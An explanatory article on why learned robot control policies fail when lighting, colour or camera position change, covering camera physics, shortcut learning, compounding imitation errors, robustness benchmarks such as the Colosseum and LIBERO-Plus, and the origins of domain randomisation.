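# Why learned robot vision fails when lighting or colour changes, and how far domain randomisation helps

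## How a change of light or colour makes a learned robot fail

Many robots now use a neural network, called a policy, to choose their movements instead of following hand-written rules. The policy receives camera images, often with joint angles and a written instruction, and outputs the next movement of an arm, a hand or a set of wheels. In behaviour cloning, a common training method, a person steers the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the person's movements. The resulting policy may work well in the room where the movements were recorded but fail at the same task next door, where only the lamps or the floor differ. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. The best-known remedy for visual shifts is domain randomisation, which means training in a simulator that randomly varies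 the colours, textures and lights in each scene.

These failures happen partly because a pixel's value combines the colour of a surface with the colour of the light on it, and partly because recordings from one room seldom contain anything that would make a network learn to separate the two.

### What a camera records

A colour camera measures light in a red, a green and a blue channel. To a fair approximation, the value in each channel is a product:

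pixel = illuminant × reflectance

The illuminant is the strength of the light in that channel, and the reflectance is the share of that light the surface sends back. Reflectance is a property of the object, so it stays the same when the bulb is changed. The formula leaves out gloss, the angle of the surface and light reflected from nearby objects. These all matter in a real room, but the problem appears even without them.

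Take a red block with reflectance (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) in red, green and blue.

| Surface | Light | Pixel | Red ÷ blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | White (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 |
| Red block (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | Bluish (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) | (0.24, 0.08, 0.20) | 1.2 |
| Dull purple block (0.24, 0.08, 0.20) | White (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) | (0.24, 0.08, 0.20) | 1.2 |

Suppose a network has learned, in effect, that a pixel with red above 0.5 belongs to the target. With this rule, the robot finds the block under the white lamp but misses it under the bluish one. A rule based on the ratio of red to blue would handle dimming better, since halving every channel leaves a ratio of 4 unchanged, but it would still fail under a tint, which changes the ratio.

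The purple block is the harder problem because under white light it gives exactly the same pixel as the red block under the bluish lamp, so no calculation on that pixel alone can tell the two blocks apart. The pixel provides three measurements, but there are six unknowns, three for the light and three for the surface. *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (2019) therefore describes removing a lamp's tint as an under-constrained problem, which software usually solves by relying on statistical regularities in the colours of lights and objects. Human vision does something similar by comparing colours across the whole scene, so a green apple still looks green at sunset.

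### What exposure control and white balance can repair

Cameras correct for light in two ways. Automatic exposure makes the whole picture brighter or darker, and automatic white balance corrects tint. In the usual white-balance procedure, described in *Revisiting Image Fusion for Multi-Illuminant White-Balance Correction* (Serrano-Lozano, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the software estimates one red-green-blue value for the light in the scene, then scales each channel so that this light comes out neutral. In the example above, dividing the pixel (0.24, 0.08, 0.20) by the lamp's value (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) gives back (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), the block's original red.

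The correction depends on the estimate of the lamp's colour. One simple estimator uses the largest red, green and blue values anywhere in the frame. It works perfectly when a sheet of white paper is in view. Without the paper, suppose the red block sits on a brown table with reflectance (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), under white light. The largest values are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the estimated lamp colour is orange. After the correction, the block is recorded as (1.0, 0.5, 1.0), a bright magenta, and the table as a pale cyan. With an estimator like this, a new table can change the recorded colour of the block even when the lamp stays the same.

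*Auto White-Balance Correction for Mixed-Illuminant Scenes* (2021) reports that better, recent estimators have errors under two degrees (the angle between the true and the estimated light) on standard datasets with a single light source. But rooms tend to have more than one. When a window lets in bluish skylight and the bulbs are warm, a single correction for the whole frame leaves a reddish or bluish tint somewhere. A block that a robot carries from the window side of a bench to the lamp side therefore changes colour in the image. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues trained a network to blend five standard white-balance settings. On mixed-light photographs from a Sony camera, its average colour error was 4.71, compared with 7.53 to 9.64 for the five older methods. The remaining error is still visible, because the smallest difference that people notice is about one unit on this scale.

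Exposure control has the same weakness with shadows, because one setting for the whole frame brightens the lit and shaded halves of a table together and leaves the edge of the shadow where it was. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026), a paper on robots that track their own position by camera, also points out that reactive exposure control lags when the light changes fast, because it works from a scene the camera has already seen. A robot that drives out of a dark corridor may therefore record a run of washed-out frames, and *Efficient Camera Exposure Control for Visual Odometry via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the resulting loss of information as a safety risk.

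Light that is too bright for the sensor causes clipping, which no later correction can undo. Under a white lamp five times as strong, the red block's colour multiplied by the light is (4.0, 1.0, 1.0). The sensor can't record values above 1.0, so it records (1.0, 1.0, 1.0), which is white. Dividing by five afterwards makes the block grey instead of red.

In a simulation experiment reported in *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the camera images that reached PI-0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained network that turns images and a written instruction into movements). With unaltered images, the robot completed the task in 97% of trials. Darkening the images by a factor of 64 cut this to 32%, and brightening the finished images raised it to 83%. Overexposing the images by a factor of 8 cut success to 34%, and darkening the finished images raised it only to 40%.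 The dark images had kept much of their detail at a low level, but overexposure had destroyed it.

The same team ran a physical test with two robot arms and four tasks. With the camera processing held fixed, PI-0.5 succeeded in 76.5% of trials under normal light and in none under low light, where the images were almost black and the arms did not start to move. A learned module that adjusted brightness and colour before the images reached the policy raised low-light success to 66.5%. The policy was the same in both cases, so the complete failure came from the camera processing and is weak evidence of what the policy had learned. The comparison did not include ordinary automatic exposure, which would presumably have recovered part of the loss.

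A change of tint alone can make a network less accurate. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) tested six well-known image classifiers on ten re-coloured versions of each test photograph, imitating a camera with the wrong white-balance setting. Accuracy fell by 10 to 11 percentage points in all six. Because the re-colouring relied on their own colour-mapping method, they also ran a test on 518 raw sensor images rendered with standard camera software. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 79.2% with automatic white balance to 73.4% with deliberately wrong settings. The two tests used different images and classes, but the smaller loss in the second is probably the safer guide to the effect of a real camera's white-balance errors, because that test didn't rely on imitation.

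Afifi and Brown attribute the weakness to the training images. People throw away photographs with a strong colour cast, so collections from the web consist mostly of correctly balanced images, and networks trained on them seldom see any others. When they added re-coloured copies to the training set, AlexNet's accuracy on badly balanced images rose from 52.6% to 67.0% in a task with a hundred classes, but its accuracy on normal images fell from 76.8% to 73.5%. In the ten-class task, which used the photographs from real camera software, accuracy on normal images did not fall.

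### Why one room teaches so little

If every demonstration takes place under the same white lamp, each pixel value equals the reflectance of the surface. A network could then find the target with the crude rule "red above 0.5". It could also estimate the lamp's light from a white bin at the edge of the image, divide it out, and test the result. Both rules give the right answer on every training image, and training measures only the error on those images, so it doesn't favour the more careful rule. The network will probably learn the crude one because it is simpler.

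The floor can cause the same problem. If the block always lay on grey concrete in training, the model can find it by picking out whatever isn't grey. On that floor, this works as well as recognising the block itself, but it fails when someone lays a blue mat, because the mat isn't grey either.

In these examples the recordings are merely silent about other lamps and floors. They can also mislead. If a laboratory recorded one task on a wooden table and another on a white one, then the colour of the table predicts the correct movement, and a network can score well without attending to the objects or the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines shortcut learning as the use of such a correlation when it is easier to learn than the rule the task intends. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the ideal in one line. Write *u* for the features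 that ought to determine the action *a*, such as an object's shape and position, and *v* for a feature that ought not to, such as the texture of the background. A good policy satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

so that once *u* is known, learning *v* changes nothing.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, asked how tightly *u* and *v* become tied when a dataset pools recordings from different places. Their simplest case has two collections of equal size that share no tasks and no backgrounds. As a measure they use normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the background reveals nothing about the task and 1 when each fixes the other. It comes out as

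4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, in bits, of tasks and of backgrounds inside the two collections. The reasoning is short. A glimpse of the background identifies the collection, which is worth one bit of information about the task, and the more variety each collection holds, the smaller that one bit is by comparison. With a single task and a single background in each collection, C is 0 and the tie is complete. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common backgrounds in each, every one of the four terms is 3 bits, C is 12, and the value falls to 0.25.

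Adding more backgrounds in each laboratory does not shrink the bit, because a background still identifies its laboratory as long as the two sets do not overlap. Overlap removes this clue, and in the team's second formula the upper limit on the tie falls to zero when the two collections share everything.

Their physical experiment varied the camera position, so it applies to colour only by analogy, though the analogy is close. They trained a vision-language-action model called π0 on one object seen from viewpoint A and another seen from viewpoint B. When they asked for the second object from viewpoint A, the robot tended to go for the first. Success on such swapped combinations was 20%, and rose to 75% after they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints. In a simulated test with a smaller model, they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used each for only one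 task, and success on new combinations dropped to zero. The equivalent in colour would be a laboratory that buys ten tablecloths and uses each for only one task. This added variety gives the network a better shortcut, because it can identify the task from the colour of the tablecloth.

More data alone does not help much either. Open X-Embodiment, the public collection that Xing and colleagues analysed, holds over a million recorded episodes, but by their measure the images within each of the datasets it combines are far less varied than those in ordinary image datasets.

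Xing and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the network relies on the wrong cue. They cite earlier findings that neural networks learn simple patterns first, and argue that features which differ strongly between collections are learned before those that differ a little. A new floor changes a large part of the image, while moving a block a few centimetres changes very little of it, even though grasping the block depends on its position.

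Simulations by Liu and colleagues show that training can change how strongly a model reacts to colour. They tinted the whole image in eight colour directions. PI-0.5's success rate stayed near its usual 97%, which they attribute to the altered images in its training. WM4A-Cosmos, a model that generates predictions of future video as well as its movements, normally succeeded in 91% of trials. Under tints of equal strength, its success rate ranged from 90% down to 0.05% depending only on the colour direction, and it did better with warm tints than with cool ones.

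### How a small error grows

A robot's mistake changes what its camera sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Suppose a shadow shifts the apparent edge of a cup, so the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and tips the cup. The camera now shows a tilted cup beside a half-closed gripper, and the policy has to choose its next movement from a view that no demonstration contained. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a misaligned grasp as its example of how a minor slip leads a cloned policy to observations outside its training. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such errors compound, as unfamiliar states make the policy less accurate and its lower accuracy leads to even less familiar states.

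Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of a task with T steps. If it recovers at once from every mistake, the expected number of bad steps is εT. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also bad, and the expected number is roughly εT²/2 as long as mistakes are rare. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to this inability to get back on track. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy that recovers averages 0.1 bad steps and the one that cannot averages about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average without recovery to about 19.

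A change of lamp affects ε, the chance of a mistake, at every step. If the new light raises ε from one in a thousand to one in fifty, the policy that cannot recover loses, on average, more than half of its 100 steps. A drop in accuracy that would be tolerable in a photo-sorting program can therefore stop a robot from finishing its task.

Theorists disagree about how fast the error must grow, mostly because they study different settings. Growth with the square of the task's length is a worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that behaviour cloning often works in practice despite it, but also that the benchmarks then in common use were all easy and missed the problems seen in real applications. For robots, the growth may be even faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as joint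 angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable by itself. Expert recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this.

The usual remedies therefore add more varied situations to the recordings. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) both list noise injection, in which small disturbances during the demonstration force the expert to show how to recover. Another method, DAgger, has the expert supply the right action for situations the learner has got itself into. Both methods teach a robot to recover from a crooked grasp, but they don't prepare it for a different lamp unless somebody changes the lamp while recording.

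Feedback from the camera can also help the robot. In Liu and colleagues' low-light trials, the arms with the adaptive camera module took longer than in good light, because the policy repeatedly used new frames to adjust the gripper before precise steps, and the policy usually succeeded. New frames help correct errors that vary from frame to frame, but they help much less with a steady tint or a fixed shadow, which causes the same error in every frame.

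### Colour to ignore and colour to use

The lamp and the floor have no bearing on how to grasp a cup, so a policy should ignore their colour. But people often name objects by colour. One instruction in the physical trials of Liu and colleagues was "Stack the green and blue blocks and cover them with the pink cup", which makes the reflectance of the blocks part of the task. In the notation above, the colour of the light belongs to *v* whether or not the instruction names a colour. The colour of an object depends on the instruction, so a ball's colour belongs to *v* for "pick up the ball" but to *u* for "pick up the red ball".

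The crudest defence against changing light is to discard colour. With the standard greyscale weights (about 0.21 for red, 0.72 for green and 0.07 for blue), the red block (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and a green block with reflectance (0.2, 0.38, 0.2) both become a grey of 0.33. A greyscale policy is therefore immune to many changes of tint but cannot follow an instruction to take the red block. *When Listening Becomes Easier* makes the general objection to such defences that an input one task can do without may be required by another.

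For the same reason, a high score under altered colours does not show that a policy can tell colours apart. Liu and colleagues rotated every hue in their simulated images by up to 180 degrees and exaggerated the colours while keeping lightness the same. PI-0.5 still completed about 96% of its tasks. A policy that finds the right object after its hue has turned into the opposite one is not using hue to find it, and may still be unable to tell a red ball from a green one of the same size.

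In principle a policy can have both. The red block under the bluish lamp and the purple block under the white lamp share a pixel value, but a white bin next to the red block reads (0.3, 0.4, 1.0), while one next to the purple block reads (1.0, 1.0, 1.0), so the picture contains the information needed to tell the blocks apart. For a network to learn to use that information, the training data must vary the lamp and include tasks that fail when the robot mistakes one colour for another. If only the lamp varies and no task depends on colour, a network that ignores colour fits the data just as well.

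## Measuring the damage one change at a time

When a robot moves to a new room, the lamp, table and camera position usually all change at once, so a failure there does not show which change caused it. To find out, researchers train a policy in one setting and then test it many times, changing one condition each time and keeping the rest the same. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) did this in simulation for 14 kinds of change and repeated a smaller version on a real arm.

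### Twenty tasks and fourteen changes

The Colosseum's 20 tasks come from RLBench, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a laptop lid or taking a plate out of a dishwasher. Short tasks take fewer than 100 control steps, and the longest can take over 1,000.

Six of the changes alter the colour, texture or size of two objects: the one the robot handles, such as a wine bottle, and the one that receives it, such as a rack. Another six alter the scene: the colour of the light, the colour and texture of the table, the texture of the walls, the position of the cameras, and the presence of extra objects on the table, known as distractors. The last two alter friction and mass, which a camera can't detect.

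For each test scene, the simulator picks a new colour from a set of 20, or a new texture from a set of 213. To vary the lighting, it picks a strength between 0 and 0.5 for each of red, green and blue and applies the same values to all three lamps, so brightness changes along with tint. The cameras shift by up to 10 centimetres along each axis and turn by up to about 3 degrees, assuming the published ranges are in metres and radians, the simulator's usual units.

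The team compared five models. Four were trained on 100 demonstrations per task, which a scripted planner produced without any of the 14 changes. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP work from flat camera images, using vision networks already trained on large collections of everyday pictures or video. PerAct and RVT also use depth, the distance to each point in the image. PerAct divides a cubic metre of workspace into a grid of small coloured cubes, while RVT builds a 3D model of the scene and redraws it from virtual viewpoints. The fifth, VoxPoser, was not trained on the tasks. It uses a language model to write code that marks where the gripper should go.

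Each model attempted every task 25 times under every condition. The positions of the objects varied between attempts, so a robot could not succeed by repeating one fixed movement.

### What each change cost

With nothing changed, RVT succeeded in 43.6% of its attempts and PerAct in 34.5%. The two flat-image models succeeded in about 3%, and VoxPoser in about 5%, with all of VoxPoser's successes on two tasks. A percentage loss means little for a model that succeeds about 15 times in 500, so the table covers only PerAct and RVT. It shows the change in success rate in percentage points, averaged over the tasks to which each change applies.

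| What changes | Tasks | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 20 | −7 | −25 |
| Colour of the handled object | 20 | −10 | −18 |
| Colour of the table | 20 | −4 | −14 |
| Colour of the light | 20 | −5 | −10 |
| Texture of the table | 20 | −11 | +2 |
| Texture of the walls | 20 | −1 | +3 |
| Camera position | 20 | +2 | −1 |
| Texture of the handled object | 10 | −9 | +2 |
| Size of the handled object | 18 | −3 | −7 |
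| Colour of the receiving object | 12–13 | −5 | −13 |
| Texture of the receiving object | 7 | −3 | +2 |
| Size of the receiving object | 8 | −5 | −9 |
| Friction | 4 | −9 | −2 |
| Mass | 4 | −6 | −3 |
| All changes at once | 20 | −27 | −37 |

Pumacay and colleagues report that success rates fall by 30 to 50% for single changes and by over 75% for all of them together. They name distractors, the colour of the handled object and lighting as the most damaging changes. The table agrees with their figure for all changes together, which reduced PerAct's successes by 79% and RVT's by 85%. But most single changes did less damage than their summary suggests. Recolouring an object reduced successes by 30% for PerAct and 40% for RVT, while new lighting reduced them by 16% and 22%. The difference probably arises because the summary averages percentage losses task by task, so a task that falls from 8%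 to zero counts as much as one that falls from 80% to zero.

Small differences between scores in the table are unreliable. With 25 attempts at each of 20 tasks, a gap of about four points can arise by chance, and each model was trained only once. A single task can also change an average a lot. PerAct opened the drawer in 28% of attempts in the familiar scene, 80% with a recoloured table and 76% with the cameras moved. There is no obvious reason why a recoloured table would make a drawer easier to open. Without this task, PerAct's loss from table colour grows from 4 points to 7, and its apparent gain from moving the cameras disappears.

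Success on a single task can also fall much more sharply than the average. RVT hung up a clothes hanger in 80% of attempts under normal conditions and in none when the light or table changed colour, yet it succeeded every time when the table had a new texture. Its success at closing a box fell from 80% to 8% when the box was recoloured. PerAct's success at scooping up a cube with a spatula fell from 76% to 36% under new light and to 16% with a new table colour. An owner who changes a lamp might therefore find that the robot can still do one job but fails completely at another.

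PerAct and RVT were almost unaffected by the camera moves because they combine colour and depth into a 3D scene before choosing a movement. A block's position in that scene stays the same when the camera shifts, provided the software is given the camera's new position. But the scene's colours still come from the pixels, so a new lamp alters them just as it would in a flat image.

VoxPoser's results changed little under any of the changes. On the block-sliding task, it succeeded in 76% of attempts under normal conditions, 72% with the block recoloured and 60% under new lighting. But the team had labelled the simulated objects by name, so VoxPoser may not have needed colour to find them.

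The collapse under all changes together can largely be explained by the separate effects of each change. If each one independently removes a share of the successes, multiplying the surviving shares for the seven visual changes that apply to all 20 tasks predicts a success rate of about 10% for PerAct and 6.4% for RVT. The actual rates were 7.2% and 6.4%, though these also reflect the remaining changes, such as size. Several moderate losses can therefore combine into near-total failure, which matters for any robot used outside the laboratory, where lamp, table and clutter may all change at once.

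Pumacay and colleagues also trained a PerAct model on 100 demonstrations per task with all the changes switched on. This raised success in the changed scenes by 21 points, but it was still below the 34.5% that the original model achieved in unchanged scenes. The same number of demonstrations had to cover far more variety, and some of the changes, such as clutter, probably make the tasks themselves harder.

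### The same changes on a real arm

For the physical test, the team 3D-printed the objects for four of the tasks so other laboratories could print identical ones. They trained one PerAct model on five human demonstrations per task and another on simulated versions of the same four tasks. They tested each model under every condition in three runs of ten attempts. They varied the light with a colour-changing spotlight, the table surface with mats, and the objects' colour with red and blue plastic.

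In the unchanged scene, the two models' success rates differed by 6.7 points. Under new light, table colours, table textures and distractors, they stayed within 5 points of each other. Recolouring the handled object cut the real robot's success by 82.6%, a much larger relative drop than in the 20-task simulation. Changing the object's size raised success by 4.3%. According to the team, PerAct could no longer work out how to grasp an object in an unfamiliar colour because its vision was trained only on the demonstrations, without earlier training on varied images.

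They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other set accounts for. It averaged 0.614. Table colour had the highest value, at 0.94, and light colour was also among the better factors, at 0.74 or more, but object colour, table texture and camera position reached only about 0.5. Each point in a fit is the score from an individual run on one of the four tasks. A high R² may therefore mean mainly that the same tasks were hard in both places, which is a weaker finding than that a change in lighting does equal damage in both.

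The team also compared three combinations of changes with three natural scenes (a workbench, a dining table and a study table), using the block-sliding task and five runs of ten attempts each. They report strong squared correlations for two of the three pairs, 0.75 and 0.83. This is less convincing than it looks, because squaring removes the sign, and the published scores show that both correlations were negative. When a run scored higher in one setting, its partner scored lower in the other. The averages are better evidence: the controlled combinations gave 24%, 64% and 36%, and the matching natural scenes gave 12%, 46% and 20%. The order is the same, but the natural scenes were harder every time, so the controlled tests probably understate the damage in an ordinary room.

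### Why newer tests put the camera first

None of the five models was a vision-language-action model, the kind that now dominates the field. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten of these on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark where their success rate averaged about 91%. They then varied seven conditions, one at a time. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, and starting the arm in a different pose lowered it by 60. The average drop was 40 points for blur and other image noise, 30 for new lighting, 30 for a new layout of objects, 25 for reworded instructions and 23 for new backgrounds.

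In this test, changing the lighting did far less damage than moving the camera, the reverse of the Colosseum's result. But the Colosseum moved its cameras only by centimetres, while Fei and colleagues moved theirs up to twice as far from the scene, or swung them around it within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. Most of the newer models also take 2D images as input and must learn how an image relates to positions in space.

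The loss from lighting changes varied widely between models. The success rate of OpenVLA, which sees the scene only from a fixed outside camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a second camera on the robot's wrist, fell only from 97.1% to 85.8%. A variant without the wrist camera lost 27 points instead of 11. With the outside view blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, but they almost always failed when both views were black.

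Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera's close-up view stays relatively stable when the light changes. The blackout shows that this view contains enough information for many attempts to succeed, but it does not test whether new lighting alters this view less than others. Even so, a wrist camera appears to be a useful defence, at least in simulation.

The team then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional recordings with varied cameras, lights, backgrounds and clutter. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras and from 92.7% to 94.9% under changed light. The test was fairly easy because the new training views lay only 5 degrees from the test views. The result still suggests that the camera ranked first largely because the original recordings all used one viewpoint.

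Scores have risen since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model that predicts how the scene will develop scored 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, compared with 98.2% in the original scenes. With new backgrounds alone, the model scored 94.1%, and two other models did better. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain unsolved problems. Another recent model, evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026), scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered scenes.

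### High scores from memorised positions

A policy can also do well under unusual lighting because it hardly uses the image to find the object. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with the objects in almost the same places. A robot that has memorised where the salad dressing stands can reach for that spot in any lighting.

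To check for this, they moved the objects. The models had all scored above 90% on the standard version, but success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the benchmark's distance units. The stronger PI-0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. The arms kept reaching for the old position. When the team removed the bottle of salad dressing, the gripper closed where the bottle used to stand. When they replaced it with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. The robot also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

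Fei and colleagues saw the same pattern. Several of their models coped well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target moved. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, usually because the robot fetched the original object.

This makes the good results for light and background on LIBERO less convincing. The models do need their cameras, since they fail when every image is black, but they may use them more to follow the arm and the general layout than to locate the target. The Colosseum is a stricter test of locating the target because its objects change position in every attempt, so a model has to find the block under the new light. That may be part of the reason why colour did relatively more damage there.

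### Coloured lamps on real robots in 2026

In *Thinking VLA*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot with one overhead camera and two wrist cameras. Their model, ThinkingVLA, generates a picture of the next stage of the task before it chooses a movement. They trained it on 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks, then lit the workspace with blue, red, pink, green or warm-white light. Each task had 20 trials in normal light and 25 under the coloured lamps, five for each colour.

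| Task | ThinkingVLA, normal light | ThinkingVLA, coloured light | PI-0.5, coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a cup | 90% | 68% | 40% |
| Place two cubes | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| Arrange letter blocks | 90% | 48% | 32% |
| Make breakfast | 70% | 52% | 28% |
| Complete an equation | 90% | 68% | 56% |
| Average | 85% | 63% | 43% |

Performance fell most on the letter blocks, perhaps because the robot has to read small marks, and a strongly coloured lamp can remove the contrast that makes them visible. With only 25 trials, the true rate could be from about 30 to 67%, rather than the measured 48%. Five trials per lamp are also too few to show which colour is worst.

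Lu and colleagues attribute part of ThinkingVLA's advantage to the altered images used in training its picture generator. UP-VLA also predicts images, but its success rate in the breakfast trials fell from 30% in normal light to zero under the coloured lamps.

PI-0.5 fell from 60% to 28% on the breakfast task and from 80% to 56% on the equation. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues described earlier, tinting the whole image barely affected the same model. A real lamp also moves shadows and highlights, and a nearly pure red light leaves the camera with almost no green or blue to measure. A model's robustness to artificial tints is therefore weak evidence that it will cope with coloured lamps.

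Milder changes did less harm in a test by Luo, Chen and colleagues (*Look Before Acting*, 2026). Their model, DeepVision-VLA, feeds detailed image features into the later layers of the network, where they had found that models tend to lose track of the relevant objects. In 20 attempts, a single robot arm had to put a banana and then a carrot on a plate. Under altered shadows and uneven light, success fell from 95% to 80% for the banana and from 95% to 90% for the carrot. For a similar model without the added features, it fell from 85% to 70% for the banana and from 90% to 70% for the carrot.

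When the workspace contained unfamiliar items such as flowers, which the team counts as a change of background, DeepVision-VLA succeeded in 90% of attempts at each step. The simpler model succeeded in 70% at the first step and 80% at the second. The largest of these losses is four attempts out of 20, so no single comparison rules out chance, though all the comparisons point in the same direction.

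### What has to stay fixed

Whether a change in lighting does more damage than a change in camera position depends partly on how large each change is, and there is no common unit for comparing degrees of camera rotation with a shift from white light to blue. Both simulated benchmarks used ranges that their designers chose. Pumacay and colleagues checked recordings from real robot datasets to confirm that the kinds of change they tested occur in practice, but a fair ranking would also require measuring the size of each change in such recordings, for instance the spread of lamp colours across a hundred kitchens and the spread of camera positions across a hundred installations.

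Fei and colleagues sorted their test scenes into five levels of difficulty by counting how many of four models failed on each one. This can't settle the question, because a lighting change counts as hard only if models already fail on it. *RoboSeed* similarly warns that the categories differ in difficulty and make-up, so a lower score in one does not establish a cause.

The tasks should also be the same under every condition. In the Colosseum, a new texture on the handled object applies to ten tasks and a change of mass to four, so their average losses are not directly comparable with the loss from light. Using the same starting positions under every condition would remove another source of chance, as long as those positions differ from the ones in training. On a real robot, the camera's exposure and white balance should also stay fixed. If they adjust automatically when the lamp changes,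 the test measures the camera and the policy together.

The results depend as much on the training data as on the test. A policy will look weak on whatever its training data kept constant, such as the lighting or the camera position. For the 2024 models that build a 3D scene, changes in object colour and clutter on the table did more damage than small camera moves. For later models trained on flat images from one viewpoint, large camera moves did about twice as much damage as new lighting. Neither ranking applies to robots in general, so anyone installing one would do better to test its policy under the lamps and from the camera mount it will use.

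## An object detector trained on random colours

One way to prepare a policy for new conditions is to vary almost everything during training. In a simulator, repainting a table takes almost no effort. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) took this approach to an extreme by training a network on scenes in random colours that resembled no real room. They then used it on a real robot without further training (zero-shot transfer). The paper gave domain randomisation its name.

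The team hypothesised that a model trained in simulation would work in the real world if the simulation varied enough, because "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

### A drone that came first

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, had already taught a drone to fly along corridors using only simulated images. They built twelve virtual hallways, trained on nine of them, and varied the furniture, lights and wall materials, such as wood, carpet and stone. From a single camera frame, the network estimated the risk of collision in each of 1,681 directions, and the drone flew towards the safest. They also argued for unrealistic variety, because a wider simulated range is more likely to include the properties of the real world.

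In one real building, the drone flew 164 metres with six collisions. In another, which had narrower and glossier corridors, it flew 55 metres with four. A simpler controller trained in the same simulator collided 13 and 7 times over nearly the same distances. Both controllers were trained on random scenes, so this comparison tests the learning method.

To test the randomisation itself, Sadeghi and Levine had networks mark the free space in 620 real corridor images. The network trained on random textures and lights did better than one trained on the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lights. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of a single corridor in one of the buildings where they took the test images. But the scan's lack of variety may have mattered more than its realism.

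Tobin and colleagues point out that the drone's simulator used about 200 materials, most of them realistic, and that avoiding walls takes little precision. They wanted to know whether a network trained on purely artificial colours could locate an object accurately enough to grasp it.

### Training in the wrong colours

Their detector takes one webcam frame and outputs the x, y and z coordinates of an object. They trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric shapes, such as a cone or a cube. The height of the table stayed fixed, so the real task was to find a position on a flat surface. The simulator made new random choices for each training image:

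| Part of the scene | Random choices |
|---|---|
| Surfaces of the objects, table, floor, background and robot | A flat colour, a gradient between two colours, or a checked pattern of two colours |
| Lights | Number, position, direction and how they produce highlights |
| Camera | Position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, direction by up to about 6 degrees, field of view by up to 5% |
| Distractors | Up to ten other objects on the table, of random number and shape |
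| Finished image | Type and amount of noise |

The target's colour was also random, so only its shape and size distinguished it. The team used a fast renderer that isn't meant to produce realistic images.

The network was a modified VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, with smaller final layers. Training reduced the L2 loss, the squared distance between the estimated position and the true one, which is always available from the simulator. At the usual learning rate, training often got stuck with a network that predicted the centre of the table as every object's position. The centre has the lowest average squared distance to objects scattered evenly around it, so it is the best guess that doesn't use the image. Lowering the learning rate to about a tenth of the usual value helped avoid this.

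### From centimetres to grasps

The team took 480 real photographs, 60 for each of eight shapes, split equally among three conditions. Averaged over the shapes, the error was 1.0 cm when the target stood alone, 1.2 cm when it stood among distractors, and 1.6 cm when another object also partly hid it. Tobin and colleagues summarise this as accuracy to within about 1.5 cm. The error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the detector still did worse on real images than on simulated ones. The worst case was a partly hidden tetrahedron, with an average error of 3.2 cm and a spread of 5.8 cm, which suggests a few very large misses.

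These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy slightly. The team trained several networks per shape and reported the best, and for some shapes different networks did best on different kinds of photograph. The team must therefore have compared the networks on the real photographs.

The accuracy was good enough for grasping. The team put two of the most reliable detectors on a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base, and used ordinary motion-planning software to move the gripper to the estimated position. They tested each detector in 20 increasingly cluttered scenes, and the robot picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, even though some targets stood close to objects of the same colour. Another detector learned to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes. In the real test, the can stood among other groceries, which the network had never seen, and the robot picked it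 up in 9 of 10 attempts. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 55%.

None of these tests measured how much accuracy the detector loses when the lighting changes. The team left the lighting uncontrolled but did not vary it on purpose, and they took all 480 photographs from one camera position. Their results do show that a detector trained on random simulated scenes can work on a real table.

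### Which kinds of variety mattered

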